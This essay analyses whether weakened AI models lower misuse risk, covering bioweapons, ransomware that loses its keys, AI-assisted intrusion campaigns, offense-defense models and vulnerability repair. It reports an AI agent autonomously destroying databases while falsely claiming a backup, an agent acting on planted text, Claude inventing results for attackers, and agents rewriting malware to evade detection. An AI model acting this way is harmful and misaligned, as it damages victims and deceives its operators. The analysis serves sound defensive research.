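Suppose 1,000 people try to make a biological weapon with no AI, with unreliable AI, or with reliable AI. Reliable AI helps more of them get as far as handling something dangerous, but it also gives better safety advice, so a smaller share of those people have an accident.

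| | No AI | Unreliable AI | Reliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reach a dangerous stage | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| Share of them who have an accident | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Accidents | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Finished weapons | 1 | 5 | 100 |

If an accident does 1 unit of harm and a finished weapon does 1,000, total harm is about 1,000 units with no AI, 5,000 with unreliable AI and 100,000 with reliable AI. Accidents are most common with unreliable AI, but they add little to the total. The unreliable version would have to attract about 20 times as many attempts as the reliable one to do more harm.

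The real figures are unknown, but the evidence supports the general pattern for biological weapons. Making them takes many steps, errors are hard to notice, and a partial result is usually worthless as a weapon. In the Active Site trial, experts expected models to more than double the completion rate, but the models did not raise it at all, and wrong advice was a large part of the reason. Weakening a capability is likely to reduce risk most in this area.

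Weakening a model also makes it less likely that someone will accidentally start an epidemic with a contagious agent. Such an accident requires a working pathogen, and to produce one, the maker has to get through most of the steps at which unreliable advice causes failure.

The case that unreliability lowers risk is weaker for experts, who can correct a model's mistakes, and for chemical weapons, where an impure product can still kill. An unreliable model can also still be riskier than no AI. In the table, it leads to five finished weapons instead of one. The Active Site trial found no such increase, but it was too small to rule one out.

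### Accidents and smaller attacks

Weakening the AI helps less when the possible harm is smaller. Suppose the 1,000 people are trying to make a poison that can hurt only a few others, so each success does 5 units of harm instead of 1,000. Total harm is then 15 units with no AI, 65 with unreliable AI and 520 with reliable AI. The unreliable AI now needs only about eight times as many attempts to do more harm than the reliable one. Such an increase is conceivable, because its developer may release it far more widely and people who have not used it may overestimate it.

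If only accidents count, the unreliable version in the example is already the worst of the three, at 40 compared with 20 for the reliable one. This result assumes that better models also make people more careful, which may be wrong. The Active Site trial can't test this assumption, because the virus was harmless and everyone had safety training.

The type of error also matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that misleading answers may deter weapon makers more effectively than refusals, because someone who is refused will look elsewhere, while a wrong answer wastes their time and leaves them confident. This is plausible, but their study did not compare the two directly, and wrong answers would also mislead legitimate researchers. Bad advice on designing an experiment mostly wastes effort, but bad advice on storing or disposing of a toxic substance can injure the user and their neighbors. A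 developer who makes a model worse at weapons-related work would do better to leave its safety advice intact.

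## Cyberattacks by people and programs of limited skill

An unfinished biological weapon usually harms nobody, but faulty *ransomware* can do more damage than ransomware that works. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that only someone with the right key can read them, and the criminals then offer to sell the key. Computer Weekly's *Vect ransomware actually destructive wiper malware* explains that ransomware is meant to be reversible. If the program loses the key, a victim without backups loses the files for good, even after paying.

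Any careless programmer who writes ransomware can lose the decryption key, and AI lets more careless programmers write it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In the first seven months of 2026, security researchers reported three cases in which attackers lost the key and AI may have been involved.

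### Three cases of lost keys

The makers of the Sicarii ransomware began advertising for criminal partners in December 2025. Each time Sicarii runs, it creates a new pair of keys and throws away the one needed to unlock the files. In January 2026 the security company Halcyon said it had "moderate confidence" that the developers may have used AI tools, which could have contributed to this error, according to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*. This is weak evidence that AI caused the problem, because the developers may not have used AI, and if they did, the mistake may still have been their own.

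The evidence is weaker still for VECT 2.0, which Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) analysed in April. When VECT attacks a file larger than 128 kilobytes, as most documents, databases and backups are, it encrypts four pieces of the file but keeps the information needed to decrypt only one. Not even the attackers can restore the other three, though a specialist may be able to salvage some data from the rest of the file, which VECT leaves unencrypted.

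Check Point suspected AI because some versions of VECT don't run on computers in certain former Soviet countries, including Ukraine. Most ransomware groups stopped sparing Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022. Check Point thought that either an AI model had written the code from outdated training data or the group had reused old code. Both theories try to explain why some versions spare Ukraine, not why VECT has the encryption error.

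VECT's makers gave the ransomware to every registered member of BreachForums, a criminal forum, whereas most ransomware groups admit partners only by reputation or for a fee. In February, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of New "Vect" RaaS Variant* reported that outside analysts thought the makers were experienced criminals. Check Point examined the code and thought they were probably newcomers. Despite the many potential users, VECT's website listed only two victims in April, though such lists can leave out victims who paid.

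The third case, JadePuffer, has much better evidence of AI involvement. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, describes an attack by a language model agent. The agent broke into a server used for building AI applications, then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration settings and deleted the originals. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere. It then deleted whole databases. Its code included a comment that the data was already backed up, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

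The attack code was full of plain-language explanations that people rarely write in throwaway scripts. The agent also went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds, and it acted on planted text in a way that required understanding it. The payment address is more ambiguous evidence. It is a standard example from Bitcoin documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, but it is also a working wallet that the operator may own. If the model reproduced it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

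JadePuffer still had a human operator. Clark clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. Aaron Walton, an analyst quoted in Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, complained that many second-hand accounts focus only on the model and overlook this person.

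These cases show that attackers sometimes destroy data by mistake, and that an AI agent can do so with little supervision. Nobody ran the same attack with both a weaker and a stronger model, so we can't tell from these cases whether the weaker one makes this mistake more often.

### When a failed attack costs more

In a hypothetical example, a company without backups would have to spend $5 million to replace its files. The ransom is $1 million, and the interruption to its work costs another $1 million whether or not it pays. If the ransomware works and the company pays, it loses $2 million. If the ransomware has lost the key, the company loses $6 million, or $7 million if it pays before finding out. A company with good backups loses $1 million in both cases.

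If four in ten victims have no backups, working ransomware costs the average victim $1.4 million, while faulty ransomware costs $3 million even if nobody wastes money on a ransom. Faulty ransomware can therefore harm victims about twice as much, contrary to the argument's third premise.

But F in the formula is the average harm of all failed attempts, and most attacks fail before they reach any files. An attacker who can't guess the password does almost no damage. The next table uses the same costs to compare 100 attacks that use a stronger model with 100 that use a weaker one. The weaker model gets in less often, and when it does get in, it loses the key half the time.

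| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Break-ins | 50 | 10 |
| Break-ins where the attacker keeps the key | 49 | 5 |
| Break-ins where the attacker loses the key | 1 | 5 |
| Total harm | $71.6 million | $22 million |

The weaker model does more harm per break-in than the stronger one, $2.2 million compared with about $1.4 million, but much less in total. Its 95 failures do an average of about $160,000 of harm each, far less than the $1.4 million from a success. It would do more total harm than the stronger model only if it broke in at least 33 times in 100 attacks and still lost half the keys.

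The effect on victims therefore depends on which part of an attack a developer makes harder. Making a model worse at breaking into networks reduces both kinds of damage, but making it worse only at writing encryption code leaves victims worse off. If a developer can limit only some of these skills, it should start with the ones an attacker needs first.

A flaw that keeps ransomware from restoring files doesn't help a criminal who wants money, but it may reduce the criminal's income less than it seems. VECT's ransom note offers to unlock up to four small files as proof that payment works. VECT can restore small files but not large ones, so a victim could test the offer, pay, and only then find that the large files are gone. The attacker can collect ransoms this way until victims learn that paying won't recover their large files.

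An attacker who wants to destroy data, such as a saboteur working for a government at war, has no use for the key, so losing it isn't a failure and the damage belongs under S in the formula.

### Many victims, little depth

Attackers with limited skill can also harm more victims. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and produce commands.

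The attacker scanned the internet for firewalls whose login pages anyone could reach, then tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls' software. It rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and thought that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

The attacker stole the complete database of user credentials at several organisations and also targeted backup servers, which can be a step towards ransomware. But they largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward attacks. When a plan from the AI didn't match what they found, they couldn't fix it, and when they met good defences, they moved on to easier targets. In their notes on one victim, they described its key systems as well protected.

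In this campaign AI mainly raised N, the number of attempts, while the attacker's limits kept S down, partly because the models couldn't make up for what their user didn't know. A more capable agent might have diagnosed the failed attacks itself and got into some of the better-defended networks. This suggests that keeping models weaker helps protect well-defended organisations. It protects organisations with poor passwords much less, since an attacker needs little help to get in.

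Other evidence suggests that unskilled attackers are using AI for more stages of an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 for how concerning its use of AI was. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. More people of low or moderate skill were using models in live operations as well as in preparing for them.

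Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. Still, just 54 of the 832 accounts used a model to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, the activity most strongly associated with a high score. The scores don't measure damage. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The number of attacks AI has added is hard to estimate because ransomware groups exaggerate. FunkSec, whose inexperienced members appeared to use AI to develop their software, listed more than 85 victims in December 2024, more than any other group that month. But many of its leaked data sets came from older campaigns, according to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025). National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents* credits a newer group with 365 victims in three months, but a bank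 the group named denies being attacked.

### Errors that get in the attackers' way

A model's mistakes can also protect the target. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people mostly chose targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

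Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check every result. When a command fails with an error message, an agent can notice and correct the problem on its own, but a person has to catch a false report of success. This checking takes time, which limits how many targets a small team can handle.

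Ordinary errors are a weaker obstacle. In September 2026 an attacker using 3AM ransomware broke into the networks of a group of British schools. A person seems to have chosen the goals while an AI agent ran many of the commands. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, the agent got details of the schools' backup software wrong, apparently because it relied on memory. But when commands failed, new ones usually followed within about a minute. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026) reports that the attack encrypted 37 machines.

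Sloppy work is also easier to detect and study. The attacker in the firewall campaign left plans, stolen credentials and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon found them. JadePuffer's code contains explanations of its aims, which defenders can look for. VECT has functions for detecting security researchers' tools, but the Windows version never runs them.

Poorly written malware can still work. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a *backdoor* (a program that lets attackers return to a machine) that an AI model probably wrote. IBM called it mediocre at best and thought a less advanced model had produced it. The backdoor still gave an experienced ransomware gang access to a server for more than a week. The gang had several other backdoors in the same network, so it could risk trying a poor one. A beginner who depended on it would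 have been in a worse position.

Better models are also removing some of these signs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite any that was recognised until it was no longer detected. Doing this repeatedly takes a fairly reliable model, so a weaker version would help defenders here.

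### Whether attackers keep losing keys

Ransomware that can't restore files should eventually stop making money. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser told Sicarii victims not to pay because they would get nothing useful back. ITWeb's *VECT ransomware* describes VECT as far more destructive and far less profitable than its makers intended. They have a lot of income to lose, since 59 percent of respondents to a survey by the security company Semperis had paid a ransom at least once, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*.

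This gives attackers a strong reason to correct the error, and researchers who warn victims about it also reveal it to the attackers. Check Point noted that VECT's makers could fix their program in a later version, though every version it had examined by late April still contained the error.

JadePuffer's operator quickly solved the problem. Sysdig published its first report on 1 July 2026, and by 20 July it had documented another attack, with new ransomware that saves the key for the attacker by a standard method. Clark (2026) attributes both attacks to the same operator in *JADEPUFFER evolves* because they use the same contact address. The new ransomware looks for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, and common security tools did not recognise it. Clark estimates that rebuilding one of a company's models would cost between $75,000 and $500,000.

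A victim who pays now has some chance of recovering the files, so the harm per victim may fall. But the new program can lock far more than one database's settings, and it gives the operator a better chance of getting paid. In the earlier example, the weaker model's ten break-ins did $22 million of harm. If the attacker fixed the problem with the key, ten break-ins would do $14 million of harm. But a profitable attack is likely to attract imitators, and about 57 percent more break-ins would bring the total back to $22 million.

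Attackers can also give up encryption altogether, which leaves them no key to lose. Many gangs already steal data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it. In July, researchers at Cybernews found a server belonging to a partner of the ransomware group The Gentlemen that held 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies. According to ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla*, the attacker used an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to steal files and work out how much each victim might pay, but did not encrypt anything.

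The model cost between $0.40 and $4 per company, not counting servers, stolen passwords and other expenses. At $4, one ransom of $100,000 would cover the model's costs for 25,000 companies. Attackers with costs this low can stay in business even if very few of their attacks succeed, so unreliability alone won't stop many of them.

Any one group that keeps attacking will probably learn to stop destroying victims' data by accident. Across all attackers, the problem may last longer, because new beginners arrive while others learn or give up. Better AI should shorten the learning period. That would spare some victims permanent loss but also turn more beginners into competent extortionists, and the second effect is probably larger if attackers were limited mainly by their inability to get paid.

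### What a capable attacker can do

The known damage from lost keys is small compared with the damage skilled attackers have done. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes several criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One of them, using AI agents for nearly all the work, broke into a software supplier and got data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

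In another case, the Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. This damage is irreversible too, because restoring encrypted files from a backup doesn't make stolen data secret again.

All of these attackers used Anthropic's weaker models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, rather than its strongest, Mythos and Fable. The cases show that the weaker models were still capable enough for serious attacks. They don't show that weaker models are more dangerous, because Anthropic restricted Mythos and Fable more tightly. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, though it picked these cases because they were unusual.

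Skill also affects how much a victim can recover. The attacker in the firewall campaign tried to get into backup servers, but often failed when an attack required more than a stolen password. A more capable attacker would destroy more backups. In the earlier example, if no victim had backups, the average cost of a working attack would rise from $1.4 million to $2 million. If the attacker wanted to cause damage and never meant to return the files, the average cost would be $6 million.

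Amateur ransomware would have to hit a very large number of companies to cause catastrophic losses. About 167 companies would each have to lose $6 million to reach California's threshold of $1 billion in damage. VECT's website listed two victims. A skilled attacker who reached 1,000 companies through one supplier would meet the same threshold if each lost $1 million. Anthropic describes one theft that affected thousands of a supplier's customers, but doesn't say how much they lost.

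The evidence therefore suggests that weaker models carry less worst-case risk, as it does for biological weapons. Their advantage is less certain for everyday cybercrime. A weaker model that is cheap, widely available and still good at getting into badly protected networks could lead to more total damage than a stronger one that few criminals can use, especially while its users are still losing decryption keys.

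## What defenders lose when a capability is cut

The argument's fourth premise is that when a developer cuts a capability, protective uses do not lose more than harmful ones. Software maintainers have to look for the same flaws as attackers, so whether the premise holds for hacking depends on how many flaws each side finds and how quickly defenders fix the ones they find.

Suppose a mistake in a web server's code lets an attacker who finds it run commands on the machine. If the server's makers find the mistake too, they can release a *patch*, a corrected version of the code, and the attacker can no longer use the mistake against machines that have installed the patch. Security researchers call a flaw that the makers don't yet know about a *zero-day*.

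Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, recounts an argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours attackers, because they may need only one flaw while defenders have to find them all. But attackers still have to turn a flaw into a break-in. Andrew Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists advantages on both sides. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, but they have to get through every layer of defence, which takes time.

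### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more into a conflict. They describe an attack with a function

E[S] = F(A, D)

where A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and E[S] is how much success the attacker can expect. The balance *scales* towards attack if the attacker does better when both investments grow in the same proportion, and towards defence if the attacker does worse.

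The proportion between the two sides' spending doesn't alone determine how well a defense works, as a border wall shows. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader walks around the wall. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader has to break through it. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the partial wall to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces bypassed in 1940.

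For software, they measure success by the number of zero-days the attacker acquires. With N flaws in the software, and effort measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average, the function is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of flaws the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side puts in one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. At five units each, the figure is 2.5. At nine it is back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero.

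As both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the advantage goes to the attacker at first and to the defender later. At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more gaps to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *gap exploitation*. At high levels, the defender has found nearly all the flaws and few gaps are left, which they call *defensive saturation*.

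This pattern also requires that defenders can stop an attack on a weak point by covering it fully. Missile defence may never achieve this, because interceptors sometimes miss and they interfere with each other when there are too many. Suppose defenders fire two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. On average, 0.9 missiles get through in an attack of ten, and nine get through in an attack of a hundred. In this case, more investment on both sides always helps the attacker, so a cut on both sides always helps the defender.

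Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to favour attackers in the short run, all else being equal, and defenders in the long run, if defenders eventually find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Weakening a model that both sides use therefore helps defenders if further improvement would still have favoured attackers, and hurts them if it would have favoured defenders.

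### An example with ten flaws

The same idea can be put in terms of probability. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender use the same AI model, each finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and the defender fixes whatever they find at once. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker holds at least one unfixed flaw is

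1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Chance that the attacker holds an unfixed flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 9% |

The attacker's chance of success is highest when the AI finds half of the flaws. If the full version finds 90 percent and the developer cuts it to 50 percent, that chance rises from 61 to 94 percent. The weaker version is safer than the full one only if it finds fewer than 10 percent of the flaws. If people without AI find 10 percent, releasing the 50 percent version is also riskier than releasing nothing.

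Larger programs make it harder for defenders to reach the safe end of the table. With 100 flaws instead of ten, the attacker's chance is still 63 percent when both sides find 99 percent of them. It falls to 10 percent only when both sides find about 99.9 percent.

These figures are invented, and they depend on three assumptions that often fail in practice: both sides have the same model, defenders repair flaws immediately, and the number of flaws is fixed.

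### Giving defenders the better model

A developer can give the full version to defenders and the weaker one to everyone else. In the next table, the full version finds 90 percent of the flaws and the weaker one finds 50 percent.

| Who has which version | Chance that the attacker holds an unfixed flaw |
|---|---|
| Both have the full version | 61% |
| Both have the weaker version | 94% |
| Defender has the full version, attacker the weaker one | 40% |
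| Attacker has the full version, defender the weaker one | 99.7% |

Restricting the full version to defenders is the best of these arrangements, and the fourth premise then holds easily because the cut affects only attackers. The worst is weakening a model that mostly defenders use while attackers get a better one elsewhere.

In April 2026, Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, to give defenders a lead. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. OpenAI also runs restricted programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source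 for the AI Era*.

The value of such a lead depends on how much better the restricted model is. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, having it gave Anthropic's partners little advantage over attackers. Either way, the lead was short, because in July Anthropic released Opus 5 to everyone, and it is almost as good at finding flaws as the restricted Mythos 5.

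### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

A lead helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose that, of the flaws they find, they fix a share r before an attacker can use them. The chance that an attacker holds a particular unfixed flaw is then p(1 − rp). The next table gives the average number of unfixed flaws, out of ten, that an attacker holds when both sides have the same model.

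| Chance of finding each flaw | Defenders fix all they find | They fix half | They fix 12 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

When repair is slow, risk no longer peaks at intermediate capability. The expression p(1 − rp) peaks at p = 1/(2r), so if r is one half or less, risk rises with capability across the whole range and the weaker version is always safer. A model that finds 90 percent of flaws is safer than one that finds 50 percent only if defenders fix more than about 71 percent of what they find.

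The 12 percent in the table comes from Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, over 3,000 of them without that outside review, and knew of fixes for 629.

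The backlog of unfixed flaws has grown. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97, according to figures relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Over about the next five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the current backlog, even with no new reports.

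Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck gives a lower figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Garrity found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 7,349 in Anthropic's public ledger. Of the remaining 5,276, the ledger listed 217, or 4 percent, as fixed. Schneier had complained in June that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to assess its results. The ledger partly addresses this complaint by giving each flaw a digital fingerprint, which anyone can use to check the details once Anthropic publishes them.

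Neither count is a good estimate of r. Many of the reports were only days or weeks old, and some of the flaws may not be worth fixing. The count also covers only open-source projects, while Glasswing's partners include large companies that can repair their own products. Large companies can fix flaws quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a figure from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days. Software makers met the team's deadline, normally 90 days, for fixing 96.9 percent of the flaws it reported. A stronger model could therefore make a large company's products safer while making a volunteer project less safe.

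An unfixed flaw that Anthropic has reported privately is no more dangerous than before, as long as attackers don't also find it. The danger comes when attackers get a model of similar ability. Delaying that model's release gives maintainers more time to fix the flaw, and the Glasswing figures suggest they need a lot of time.

### Why repair is slow

Many important open-source projects have very few maintainers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that the reports and enquiries it receives had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70.

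Someone also has to work out which reports are real. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He had checked 34 by early November, and 19 of those were not vulnerabilities, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He had confirmed six as real but low-severity.

Less capable models can make this problem worse. In January 2026, before Mythos Preview, Stenberg ended curl's payments for reported flaws because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that this changed in the spring, when maintainers began to receive large numbers of relevant findings from better models. A maintainer who receives a hundred doubtful findings from strangers has to read them all, while an attacker can test a doubtful finding in private and discard it if it fails. An unreliable tool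 may therefore burden defenders more than attackers. In the formula, bad reports lower r as well as p.

Money and staff could raise r. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) describes Project Lightwell, in which IBM and Red Hat plan to spend $5 billion and use 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. In July, the US government announced a scheme to receive reports and coordinate repairs. If such efforts succeed, there will be less reason to weaken models that find flaws, because defenders can make better use of the full version.

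### Patches that nobody installs

A fix protects only the machines that receive it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, however many people install it. Murphy and Stone are concerned with *trailing-edge organisations*, companies that depend on old software, have few security staff and update slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

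The credit agency Equifax is one example. On 6 March 2017, the makers of a widely used programming tool announced a critical flaw in it. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but overlooked an old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans. Also in May 2017, the WannaCry attack, which caused more than $4 billion in losses, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

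Large companies don't necessarily patch faster than small ones. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget that he estimated Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw.

Attackers can also locate a flaw by comparing the old code with the patched version. Turning that knowledge into a working exploit used to take skill and time. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview did it within hours for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows, at about $2,000 each.

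Suppose a company installs every patch after 40 days. If attackers need 60 days to build an exploit from a patch, the company is safe. If a weaker model cuts this to 30 days, the company is exposed for 10 days. If the full version cuts it to one day, the company is exposed for 39. For companies this slow to patch, each reduction in the model's capability helps. Defenders' success at finding flaws can even hurt these companies for a time, because attackers are likely to turn each new patch into an exploit before the companies install it.

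But holding models back doesn't protect these companies from flaws that attackers find first. Hellekson said that by some measures attackers now begin exploiting flaws seven days before anyone else knows about them. Only finding those flaws sooner helps. Slow organisations also benefit when their suppliers find flaws before releasing a product. Murphy and Stone expect AI review of new code to favour defence in the long run, but they note that most of the code now in use isn't new.

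Skill at finding flaws helps defenders wherever flaws can be repaired quickly, while skill at writing exploits hurts them wherever fixes are installed slowly. Exploit writing also has protective uses, since a working exploit proves to a busy maintainer that a flaw is real. If a developer has to cut one of these skills, cutting exploit writing should still harm defenders less, and Opus 5 has roughly the profile that choice would produce.

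### Overlapping discoveries and new flaws

The ten-flaw example also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. Older evidence suggested that they rarely found the same flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports estimates from a model of the market for flaws, which put the overlap between the two sides' discoveries at 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in mature software. Rescorla concluded that if attackers are unlikely to know about the flaws that defenders find, fixing those flaws does little to disarm attackers, so defenders lose little when they can't search.

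AI tools probably increase the overlap. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 that duplicate reports had made its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", Infosecurity Magazine reports. Researchers who ran the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders. Suppose an attacker finds five of the ten flaws. If the defender searches independently and also finds half, the attacker is left with 2.5 on average. If the same tool leads the defender to 90 percent of the attacker's finds, the attacker is left with only 0.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that correlation favours the defender.

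This strengthens the case for giving defenders the full version. If it finds every flaw that the weaker public version finds, defenders can fix all of those flaws, provided they get to them in time.

Programmers also add new flaws with every update. In another invented example, a program gains five flaws a year, both sides search all of it once a year, and defenders fix what they find at once. After ten years, the attacker holds an average of 2.5 unfixed flaws if each search finds 1 percent of the flaws present, 10.6 if it finds 10 percent, 3.3 at 50 percent and 0.5 at 90 percent. Risk still rises and then falls as models get stronger, but it now peaks at a much weaker model, because flaws that neither side finds pile up and the attacker gets many chances to find them. This assumes that a flaw is no harder to find after ten failed searches than after one. In practice, the flaws that survive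 are probably the ones that are harder to find, and each new generation of models may find some that the last one missed.

### Filters that stop defensive work

A filter can't reliably identify who is making a request or why, because a programmer checking their own code for flaws and a thief checking someone else's can type the same words. Fable 5's cyber filter blocked searches for flaws in source code, the human-readable text of a program, even though such searches are a routine part of defensive work.

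For Opus 5, Anthropic removed this block to help customers make the software they write more secure. It kept the block on *compiled* programs, the machine-readable form that companies ship to users.

Falling back to an older model can help or harm defenders, depending on how fast they fix flaws. On Anthropic's test of finding flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5 succeeds on 80 percent of targets and Opus 4.8 on 38.5 percent. Suppose attackers and defenders each find flaws at these rates. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with an average of 1.6 flaws out of ten when both sides use the stronger model and 2.4 when both use the weaker one, so falling back helps attackers. If defenders fix only 12 percent of what they find, attackers are left with 7.2 flaws with the stronger model and 3.7 with the weaker one, so falling back roughly halves the number they can use.

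The line between source code and compiled programs is sensible but imperfect. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can, and some defenders have only the compiled program. Murphy and Stone write that after the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL was disclosed in 2014, some owners of industrial equipment never received a fix because the maker had gone out of business. If such an owner asked for help searching the equipment's software for flaws, the filter would block the request.

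Anthropic handles such cases through its Cyber Verification Program. Approved defenders can get exemptions to research and verify flaws, or to look for flaws that companies pay people to report. Businesses can also apply to use the model for *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses.

Checking users this way comes closest to the arrangement that did best in the earlier table, where defenders get the full version and attackers get the weaker one. It works less well for defenders who can't easily get approval. A bank has staff to fill in the application, but a volunteer who maintains a critical library in the evenings may not bother. Similarly, IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026) points out that Glasswing gave large technology companies a head start while everyone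 else had to prepare for the patches. In October, Anthropic launched a service that lets open-source maintainers request a scan of their own code, so they get the results without strangers getting the model.

### Defence against biological weapons

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and their result may not hold in biology. Someone who learns of a dangerous virus can't repair everyone's immune system the way a software company can copy a patch to a million machines. Scientists had the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but even with an exceptional effort, regulators in Europe and North America didn't authorise a vaccine until that December. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and many people refused them.

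In the terms of the ten-flaw example, r is small in biology for any threat an attacker could release within months, so risk should rise with capability over most or all of the range. Saturation also looks far off, because defenders would need vaccines, treatments or other protection against nearly every agent someone could make. Defenders therefore lose less protection in biology than in software when a capability is weakened, at least in the short run.

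Some biological defences, such as better ventilation, protective masks and early detection of outbreaks, work against many pathogens, so people don't need to know the threat in advance. AI could help people develop these defences. A model can help a lot with ventilation even if it has no information on how to make a virus, so a developer can cut the dangerous knowledge and keep most of the protective use. This is much harder in software, because attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw.

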